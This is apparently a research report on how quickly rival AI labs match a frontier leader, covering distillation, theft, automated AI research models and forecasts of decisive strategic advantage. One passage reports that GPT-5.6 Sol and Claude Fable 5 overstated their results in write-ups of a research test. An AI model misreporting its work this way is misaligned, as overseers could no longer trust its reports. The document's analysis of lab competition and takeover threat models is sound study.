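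Followers can save a great deal of compute by copying. Frontier labs use most of their compute on experiments, many of which presumably fail, and a follower that knows which experiment worked can skip the others. In practice the saving is only partial. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese labs with far less compute than the leaders, still use much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. The leader can also copy its followers, since it reads their papers. And some methods help mainly at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves large models as much as 10 to 50 times more compute would, with smaller gains in small models. A lab with few chips may therefore gain little from such a method even if it understands it perfectly.

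Followers can learn from a product even when the leader doesn't publish its method. They can test what it does, how long it takes and where it fails. The most useful thing they learn may be that the product is possible, because they can then move staff and chips to a problem they might otherwise have thought too risky. After Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, using limited public information.

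### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released early versions of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Its rivals followed quickly:

| Date | Lab | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview and o1-mini |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite preview |
| November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ preview |
| December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1, with open weights and a paper |
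| January 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 |
| February 2025 | xAI | Grok 3, with a reasoning mode |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

OpenAI's announcement left out the training data, the model's size and the details of the algorithm. But it disclosed that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. In this kind of training, a model tries many answers, and the ones that earn a reward become more likely. Charts showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. OpenAI also published several full chains of thought, in which the model tried an approach, found a mistake and started again.

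From this alone, a rival could conclude that the approach worked, that much more compute would improve the results, and roughly what success looked like, but not how OpenAI decided which answers to reward. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through many lines of reasoning, or that a second model graded each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that neither worked well for it. Its R1 model learned to reason mainly from a simpler reward, given for reaching the right final answer in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check it. DeepSeek was already close when OpenAI showed that the goal was reachable, having published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, months before o1 came out.

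DeepSeek developed R1 quickly and with relatively little computation. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, against a very rough guess of ten times as many for o1. This was partly because a lab can add reasoning to a model it already has. The researcher Longpre told Fast Company Middle East that followers can adapt faster when progress comes from further training of existing models, because they don't have to train new ones from scratch.

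DeepSeek may have had help beyond the public announcement. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused it in a joint advisory of training R1 on the outputs of American models. However, most of the models they list for DeepSeek, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could only have helped with later versions. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out before R1, but neither was a reasoning model.

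R1 did not match o1 at everything. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that, on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, no open-weight model had caught up with o1 after 11 months. *How far behind are open models*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the release of R1 and then grew. By contrast, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that open models now catch up much faster. They divide recent history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and report that the time open models took to match the first closed model halved from each era to the next.

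Both findings could be right. Cloutier and colleagues measured the time to match a fixed target, the first model of its kind, while the 17-benchmark study compared followers with a frontier that kept moving. Rivals may be getting quicker at reproducing the first version of a breakthrough while the leader uses those months to build a better one. The o1 case suggests that if the final step to human-level AI is a single method that the leader announces, rivals with enough compute could have a working version in two to five months. It is much weaker evidence of how soon rivals would match a leader that announces nothing.

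### Hiring and trade secrets

As soon as researchers change jobs, they can tell their new employer which ideas worked and, just as usefully, which failed. California, where most of the American labs are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar staff from joining a competitor. Employees may take their general skills with them but not confidential information, and this distinction is hard to enforce when a secret can be stated in one sentence.

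Hiring helps the leading labs keep level with one another more than it helps poorer labs catch up. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic typically earns around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Some people leave rich labs for poorer ones, but higher pay encourages them to move in the other direction.

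Companies have started suing to protect their trade secrets. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protection for AI technology. In the main case between two frontier labs, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets through former employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on June 15, 2026. She held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to take its secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). She also refused to let xAI amend its complaint again (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*).

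Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees on July 10. It later alleged that at least 11 more had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Law360 describes the case as being about consumer hardware, so it will reveal little about how training methods spread. The xAI ruling matters more here because a lab that loses a researcher to a rival has to show that the rival itself knowingly obtained or used the secret, and the rival would hold most of the evidence.

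### Distillation and theft

Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about labs that distill a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use. They send the model many questions, often through false accounts or resellers, and train their own model on the answers.

Distillation needs surprisingly little data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But small distilled models lose much of the original model's knowledge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tasks they were trained for, and a lab still needs its own reinforcement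 learning to build a strong reasoner. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further, but probably not far enough to offset the roughly tenfold compute disadvantage many Chinese labs face.

US officials describe a much larger effect. The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of Chinese labs' strategy, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The agencies cite billions of tokens taken over millions of requests, but those figures don't show how much weaker the Chinese models would have been without the data.

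In the most prominent accusation, the White House said in July 2026 that Moonshot had secretly distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Kimi K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), and access to Fable 5 was paused for part of that time. If a main training run takes about three months, Moonshot must have started K3's before Fable 5 was released. Fable 5's answers could have improved K3 in the last weeks of training, but they can't account for most of its ability. The agencies also list older Claude and GPT models among Moonshot's sources, which could have contributed earlier.

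Representative Pat Harrigan thinks that China trails on purpose. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), he says that rivals may prefer to stay six to 12 months behind, copying American models for 5–10% of the cost, and then spend heavily to leap ahead if the American industry falters. If he is right, the present lag is weak evidence of how fast China could move. But Anthropic cites executives at several top Chinese labs who name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint, and a lab that was holding back by choice would not face that shortage.

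Theft can transfer more than distillation, and faster. A lab that stole the weights of the leader's model, the numbers that training produces, could use the model as soon as it was running on enough chips. The lab still wouldn't know how to train the next model, so the stolen weights would become less valuable as the leader moved on. A stolen training method would take months to become useful, because the lab would have to train a model with it, but it would stay useful for longer. A lab that stole both could start level with the leader and stay close.

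### Meta fell behind with money to spare

Meta had almost everything a follower needs. Cloutier and colleagues judge that in 2023 its Llama 2 was the first open-weight model to approach the frontier. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the leading open models were almost always Llamas for a time, but by February 2026 the ones people discussed all came from China.

The turning point was Llama 4. Meta released it in April 2025, seven months after o1 and three months after DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its training, yet the new models did not reason at length before answering. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest of them, Behemoth, in favour of a closed model. It then spent heavily to recover. In 2025 it put more than $70 billion into data centres and other capital projects, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale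 AI, and offered some researchers packages reportedly worth over $100 million. In August 2026 its best model was still about six months behind the frontier, level with the best from DeepSeek, a far smaller company.

The remaining explanation for this is execution: which ideas a lab bets on, how good its data is, and how well its teams work together. Meta lacked neither chips nor information, since it had far more compute than DeepSeek and the recipe for a reasoning model was free to download. The 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same company suggests how much can go wrong in a single training run, and a failed run at the largest scale can set a lab back by months. Meta did stay within about six months of a fast-moving frontier. But a rival with ample money and public instructions can take more than a year to catch up, and might never do so.

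### What would slow diffusion

A widening compute gap would slow followers most, because knowing a method doesn't help a lab that can't afford the compute to use it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically that whether the leader's advantage in performance lasts depends on how performance is measured. Suppose two labs' effective compute (raw compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) grows exponentially, but the leader's grows faster. The labs eventually converge on any test with a maximum score, since both approach the maximum, but the leader can stay ahead forever on an open-ended measure, such as the longest task a model can complete. The boundary between a shrinking gap and a growing one is a measure that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute, on which the gap settles at a constant size.

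Human-level AI is a fixed threshold, so by this reasoning a follower whose compute keeps growing would reach it eventually, though the wait could be long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs start level and use the same methods, but the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year while the follower's grows threefold. The follower needs 2.1 years to reach what the leader reaches in one, and 4.2 years to reach what the leader reaches in two, so the lag grows from 1.1 years to 2.2. Anthropic expects that if the US closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped distillation, it could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. These measures would do little to give OpenAI, Anthropic or Google a lead over one another, because all three can buy chips on a huge scale.

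Tighter security would prevent theft and make leaks rarer, especially if only a few people knew a whole training recipe. But it would also slow the leader's own research, since its staff could build less on one another's work, and a rival could still hire one of the people who knew the recipe.

Labs can make distillation harder on their own. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation in October 2026, because some had done so to extract the model's reasoning. The three security agencies also advised labs to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. These defences work only on a lab's own service. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points out that a follower can also buy records of other people's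 conversations, which is much harder to prevent.

Congress has debated the problem since the spring but has not agreed on a law. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably too weak to stop organised distillation. A House committee unanimously passed the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on April 22. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. On November 15, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill.

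Senators from both parties introduced a similar bill, the *BLADE Act* (2026), and in October two House members proposed that the government's standards institute write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation. By mid-October the administration had issued accusations and warnings but had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts American exports to the companies on it. China has threatened countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese models.

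A leading lab could slow diffusion without any new law by releasing less. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, so rivals had few chances to query it or train on its answers. If a lab kept its first human-level model to itself and announced nothing, followers would have no papers or product to learn from and would not know that human-level AI was achievable. They could still buy compute, do their own research and hire people who had seen the model work.

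## Does automated AI research widen a lead or close it?

In automated AI research, AI systems design, run and interpret AI experiments. Each better model speeds up the search for the next one, and this feedback might let a leader pull away from its rivals. But rivals might rent, imitate or steal the leader's models and get much of the same help. The feedback would almost certainly widen the capability gap between labs. Its effect on the calendar lag, meaning how long after the leader a rival reaches human-level AI, depends mainly on how much compute each lab has and who can use the best models.

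### How a short lag becomes a large gap

Gan's illustrative model, introduced earlier, shows the case for widening most clearly. Its capability scale, F, runs from 0 (the automated coder) to 1 (top-expert-dominating AI). Two things make the leader faster as it climbs. Its compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so growing compute alone doubles the speed once a year. Better models help too. Gan assumes that, with the same compute, research runs ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. After t months, the leader's speed in points of F per month is

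speed = 0.0123 × 2^(t/12) × 10^F

The first number is the speed at the start, the second factor is the effect of growing compute, and the third is the effect of better models. Dividing both sides by 10^F and adding up the progress since month 0 gives the leader's level at any date:

10^(−F) = 1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)

The constant 0.492 makes the leader reach F = 1 after 18 months. After 12 months, the bracket equals 1, so 10^(−F) is 0.508 and F is 0.29. At that point the leader has used two-thirds of the time but covered less than a third of the scale. By month 18 it is progressing 28 times as fast as at the start.

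Now suppose a rival follows exactly the same path a few months later:

| Rival's lag | Gap when the leader reaches 0 | Rival's level when the leader reaches 1 | Gap when the leader reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Three months | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Six months | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The rival stays six months behind throughout, but the leader's advantage grows at least twelvefold. By the end, the leader's models speed up research tenfold compared with the automated coder, while the rival's models only double its speed. This is when the leader would have the largest advantage to use for safety work, for defence or against its competitors.

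Human-level AI is probably below 1 on this scale. If it is at 0.5, a rival six months behind would be at 0.18 when the leader reached 0.5, a gap of 0.32.

AI doing research causes only part of this widening. If better models gave no help and only compute grew, a rival six months behind would be at 0.55 when the leader reached 1. The assumed tenfold speed-up lowers that to 0.29. The rival's position also depends on how long the leader takes, and would be 0.40 if the leader took 36 months instead of 18.

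### What happens to the lag itself

The table above holds the lag fixed, and this contains a hidden assumption about compute. A rival that follows the leader's path six months later has the compute the leader had six months ago, which is half of what the leader has now. With a different amount of compute, the rival's lag would change along the way. Gan's equations give these results for a rival that starts six months behind and copies nothing:

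| Rival's compute compared with the leader's | Rival's level when the leader reaches 1 | Months until the rival also reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| Half | 0.29 | 6.0 |
| A quarter | 0.16 | 10.7 |

With equal compute, the rival's lag shrinks from six months to less than two, even as the capability gap grows from 0.06 to 0.39. This is because the rival gets as much help from its own models at each capability level as the leader got there. That help speeds up both labs, so it doesn't favour the leader in calendar time. The rival also repeats the leader's earlier work with more chips than the leader had at the time.

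A leading lab whose models speed up research gains months on its rivals if its compute grows faster than theirs or if it has a method they can't copy, but the speedup alone doesn't guarantee this.

This agrees with Parrack's main argument that the American advantage over China rests on compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Gan's square-root rule gives nearly the same figure, 1.87. In Gan's model, a rival with that disadvantage that started six months behind would finish almost ten months behind.

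Automation makes compute more important because chips can then run the researchers as well as the experiments. A lab with a capable research model can add researchers by running more copies of it instead of finding and hiring people. Parrack adds that a country with more chips could run more AI workers throughout its economy and armed forces, even if its models were no better than its rival's. Two developers whose models have equal capability scores could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

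The differences in compute among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are probably much smaller than those between American and Chinese labs. If so, automated research could shorten the time the other two take to catch up with the leader, although the leader would briefly have much more capable models.

### Adding what followers copy

These calculations leave out diffusion. Gan adds it with one more term:

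follower's speed = own research + 0.106 × (leader's F − follower's F)

Each month, the follower gains 10.6% of the remaining gap by picking up what the leader knows.

The 12 months that Gan's follower needs to catch a halted leader is an input, and Gan chose the follower's research speed and the diffusion rate to fit it. The 4.4 months for a follower with the leader's compute is a result of the model, but it still depends on the other assumptions. Between these two cases, Gan varied how much of the follower's early progress came from its own research:

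| Follower's research speed compared with the leader's | Share of early progress from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 |
| 0.71 | none | 6.0 |
| 1.00 | none | 4.4 |

The first column compares the two labs at the same capability and date. In the first row, Gan's main case, the follower's research runs only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. That is hard to reconcile with Parrack's estimate that an American lab's research is 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese lab's. At that ratio, the Chinese lab would fall between the third and fourth rows and would catch a halted leader in roughly seven months. Either the 12-month estimate is too long, or Chinese labs use their chips much less effectively than American labs do.

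If neither side stops, whether the lead widens or narrows depends on how it is measured. In Gan's main case, the follower's capability is only about 0.36 when the leader's reaches 1, and the gap between them has grown elevenfold. Over the same period, the follower's calendar lag falls from six months to about five, and the time it would need to catch a halted leader falls from 12 months to about ten.

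All of these results depend on assumed inputs. The 18-month period comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose published forecasts for the same period have medians of nine to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. The six-month doubling of compute matches the growth in training compute since the early 2010s, according to a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), but chip shortages could slow it. The tenfold speed-up and the steady rate of diffusion are simply assumed, and a leader that stopped publishing and releasing models would presumably slow diffusion.

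### Using the leader's model to overtake the leader

A follower may be able to skip some of the work. Suppose a leader uses its first model to build a second, uses the second to build a third, and then sells the public access to the third. A follower could rent the third model and use it to help build a fourth. It would start its research with the leader's best tool without having paid to develop the first two models.

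This differs from distillation because the follower uses the rented model to do research, including writing code, planning experiments and interpreting results. The follower would need good engineers and enough compute to carry out what the model proposed.

Gan's equations leave out this possibility, because they tie each lab's research speed to its own best model. But they can still show how much it might matter. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader but can rent a model as good as the leader's best from two months ago. When the leader has just reached the automated coder, renting speeds up the rival's research by about 9%, because the rented model is only slightly better than the rival's own. When the leader reaches the top of the scale, renting doubles the rival's research speed, and if the leader sold access to its latest model, the rival's research would run five times as fast.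 The faster AI progresses, the more a follower gains from access to a recent model.

The cost of using AI for research wouldn't stop a rich rival. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A rival that paid the same for 250 working days would spend $600,000 per researcher a year, which a lab buying billions of dollars of chips could afford.

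*iCoder-27B* (2026) reports that an AI agent led the creation of a coding model with 27 billion parameters that competes with much larger open models and with leading closed ones. But people first had to write down how experienced teams build models, as short procedures backed by reusable code. An agent that can follow expert instructions is more valuable to a lab that has experts to write them. A specialised coding model is also far easier to build than a general model at the frontier.

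The leader's obvious defence is to keep its best model for internal use. It could sell an older or weaker model, a strong model that works only in a narrow field, or finished products that its AI helped to make. It could also cap each customer's usage, since running a large research team of AI agents takes a lot of compute. In Gan's terms, a rival that can rent nothing better than its own model gains nothing from renting. But the leader would give up some of the revenue it would need to buy chips.

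Withholding a model doesn't stop theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, while stopping a top-priority operation by a powerful state would take level five. They expect moving up the scale to take much longer than a few months. Their argument concerns theft by states, but a rival American company would risk ruin if caught stealing a model.

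A stolen model would also stay useful for longer if it could do AI research as well as the leader's staff, because it could help the thief work out how to train its successor. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies, which again favours a rival with plenty of compute.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason to expect rivals to follow closely. If each further gain in capability takes more effort than the last, extending the frontier is harder than catching up with it, especially for a follower that can learn from the leader's models. They concede that algorithms discovered by AI might not fit this pattern, at least for a while. If every improvement made the next one easier to find, the leader could pull far ahead before anyone could copy it.

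### When a lead feeds on itself

The economic study by RAND asks when a temporary lead becomes permanent. It models two economies and follows the gap in how good their AI is (the technology gap) and the gap in how widely they use it (the deployment gap). Leaving out temporary advantages and shortages of chips, the model is

change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

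The number a is negative if the follower tends to catch up in technology, and d is always negative in the study's main simulations. The number b measures how much the leader learns from wider use of its AI, and c measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. When capital can also adjust quickly, a lead grows without limit under either of two conditions.

Under the first condition, a + d is greater than zero. This requires a large positive a, meaning that better AI speeds up the leader's research faster than the follower can copy the results. This feedback is usually called an intelligence explosion.

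The second condition is that b × c is greater than a × d, which means learning from use outweighs the forces that close both gaps. The lead then widens even without an intelligence explosion. In RAND's example of this "flywheel", a and d are both −0.2 and b and c are both 0.9. This makes b × c 0.81 and a × d 0.04, so the leader pulls away. In an example where AI progress stalls, b × c is only 0.005 and a × d is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

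RAND finds that a shortage of chips can hold back the follower more than the leader, even though it limits how widely the leader can use its AI. This happens if the leader earns more from its AI and spends the money on chips, so that its capacity grows faster than the follower's. For AI companies, this may be the most familiar way to gain a lasting lead, since a lab with more customers can buy more compute for its next model.

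These conditions apply only loosely to companies, because RAND's model covers whole economies in which AI can replace human workers completely. The study also assumes slow copying, and even its fastest setting would take a little over two years to halve a technology gap. Gan's rate would halve it in six and a half months, which is closer to what happened after o1, when rivals released reasoning models within two to five months. Using Gan's rate in RAND's flywheel example raises a × d from 0.04 to about 0.26. The leader would still pull away, but it would no longer do so if the flywheel were half as strong in each direction.

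In its case for an intelligence explosion, which has the highest value of a, the study also assumed that only the leader had automated AI research and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up in software progress remained as a gap between the two sides. If several labs automate their research within a few months of one another, the first assumption would hold only briefly.

A leader that keeps its best model internal protects its research advantage, but it learns less from customers and earns less to spend on chips. The research advantage would have to be large enough to make up for both losses.

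### How much research AI already does

The arguments for a widening gap apply fully only once AI does most of the research. In late 2026, it does a large and growing share at the leading labs, but people still direct the work.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of this acceleration.

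The size of Anthropic's lead depends largely on whether its rivals have sped up as well. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic might have accelerated more than its rivals, but METR offers two other explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

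Suppose a difference of this size is real, and two labs start level. If one then advances at 1.9 times the old pace and the other at 1.4 times, the slower lab would be just over three months behind after a year. If every lab sped up by the same factor, human-level AI would arrive sooner, but no lab would gain a lead.

OpenAI reports rapid gains in its own automation. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November instalment estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

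| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The October success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needed five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, agents working alone would finish about one project in fifty. The same agents can still save researchers a great deal of time if people correct the failures. In September, OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than its measures of coding and experiments.

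Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI speeds up its research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted the lab's Koray Kavukcuoglu as calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October account deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, but the effect may have grown since.

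Google's progress counts against the idea that automation is already widening the gap between labs. That same October, its Gemini 4 Argon cut Google's lag from about five months to less than two. Google credited the model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment, and it reported no research speed-up, while the labs it was catching up with reported large ones.

### The work that AI still does badly

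Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. At that pace, a rival six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader can. This ratio stays the same as long as the doubling time does, so the leader would pull away on this measure only if the doubling time shortened or the rival slowed down.

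The results were much weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. The choice of a research direction is hard to check because it can take months to learn whether it was good.

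*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the test most relevant to secret discoveries. It examined whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the AI had never seen. The human method trains a model to teach itself from its past mistakes. Given thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

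This result counts against both sides of the argument. If AI can't yet invent such methods, it can't yet make the many discoveries that would put a leader out of reach, but a follower also can't rely on it to rediscover a method the leader has kept secret. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still fell short of its full improvement, so a leak would probably save a follower much of the work but not all of it. The test covered only one method, and the models that failed it were already several months old.

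If AI does learn to invent such methods, chips could become the main limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident in the first link but only slightly more confident in the second. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would block nearly all gains from extra labour, but the shortage could still limit gains later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in larger training runs, so a lab with brilliant automated researchers but too few chips might not find them. A rival with more compute could then overtake the lab that automated its research first.

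## How likely is it that a rival arrives within months?

Between March 2023 and June 2026, another lab matched each leading public model within a year, and usually within six months. If labs keep releasing their best models, a rival would probably reach human-level AI within six months of the first lab. That estimate is much less reliable if the leader works in secret, and a government could lengthen or shorten the gap by limiting compute or training.

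### What forecasters have predicted

Few published forecasts give a date by which a second lab would match the first. Most are instead about how long a lead one project would need to dominate the rest.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that a lead of months could be decisive if the leader reached strong superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, before anyone else. Bostrom compared the lead with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence. He thought the leader of a major technology project was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before its nearest rival had begun. If it lasted many years, several projects could go through it together. A typical lead would therefore be enough, but only if the takeoff was fast.

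Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on this part of the book, gave a reason to expect close rivals. Until a project's AI contributes more to its own progress than the outside world does, most of the improvement comes from outside, so other projects should be improving about as fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in the same discussion that, unless capabilities changed rapidly, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. He described one way a small company could suddenly dominate, though he thought it unlikely. If the ability to do AI research abruptly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

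Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a slow takeoff could also produce one dominant project. Kokotajlo wrote that a great power of the industrial era with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered everyone else. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead shrinks to between three years and about four months. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a slow takeoff would include a single project able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

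Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how a project could get that far ahead without doing more research than the rest of the world. In an example with invented numbers, the leader makes 12 secret discoveries a year, the second project makes 10, and everyone else publishes 100 that both can use. The leader is two discoveries ahead after one year and ten ahead after five, although it makes only a tenth of all discoveries. This result depends on secrecy. If leaks let the second project close half the gap each year, the lead would level off at about four discoveries. Kokotajlo soon added a note that he intended to write a significantly improved version of the argument.

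In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" with the best project a year ahead. Leaks, spying and sales then narrow the lead to six months. He thought a one-year gap was normal for technology projects, but the gaps between frontier labs have since been shorter.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional leading American lab, OpenBrain, that builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher that August, with other American labs three to nine months behind. One author later came to think that the real labs were closer together than this. He still considered a lead of a couple of months plausible within a few years, because unusually close races tend not to stay that close.

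The scenario places China three to six months behind through 2028. The AI Futures Project attributed this gap mainly to compute. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, split among many companies, and China had about 15%. If China pooled 10% of the world's chips in one national project, the leading American project, with 15–20%, would have at most twice as many. The group also expected leaks to keep the big companies in both countries within about a year of one another. Chinese models have recently taken five to eight months to pass American record-holders, so the forecast has so far slightly overestimated China's speed.

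Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a median date of September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for one that meets a stricter standard. They expected superintelligence 28 months after the weaker milestone, with a range from about eight months to almost ten years. On these figures, a rival six months behind would reach weakly general AI before the leader reached superintelligence, even if the leader took only eight months.

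On a related question listed beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, forecasters gave Alphabet a 33% chance of developing artificial general intelligence first, Anthropic 26% and OpenAI 22%. Although these chances are close, the first lab could still finish far ahead of the second. On another listed question, forecasters gave a 5% chance that an AI company would dominate the economy five years after artificial general intelligence arrived. None of these questions covers how far behind the second lab would be, so the best evidence on that is how long past leads have lasted.

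### A base rate from past leads

A lab takes the lead by beating the leading model's score. If both labs release their models equally promptly, the time between the two releases is therefore an upper limit on how long the new leader took to match that score. In Epoch AI's September data, seven of the nine leading models that another lab overtook had led for less than three months, and only GPT-4 had led for more than six.

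This count makes followers look faster than they were, because it leaves out models that their own makers replaced. OpenAI's o3 led for eight weeks before OpenAI released o3-pro, but another lab took 216 days to match o3. A fairer method is to measure how long another lab took to match each of the 17 models that had led and lost the lead by June 2026. The median was 96 days.

Human-level AI is a fixed threshold, so even this measure isn't quite right. The leader's first model beyond the threshold might pass it easily, and a rival would only have to reach it. For example, OpenAI first passed a score of 140 on the Epoch index with o1 in December 2024. Anthropic passed it 69 days later with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was still slightly weaker than o1.

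Repeating this for every score between those of GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro gives a median wait of 47 days. But that range starts just above GPT-4's score, so it leaves out the largest jump in the data, from about 113 for the June 2023 version of OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo to 126 for GPT-4. Including the scores in between makes the followers look slower.

| What is counted | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
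|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models that lost their place to another lab | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| All leading models, until another lab matched them | 8 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
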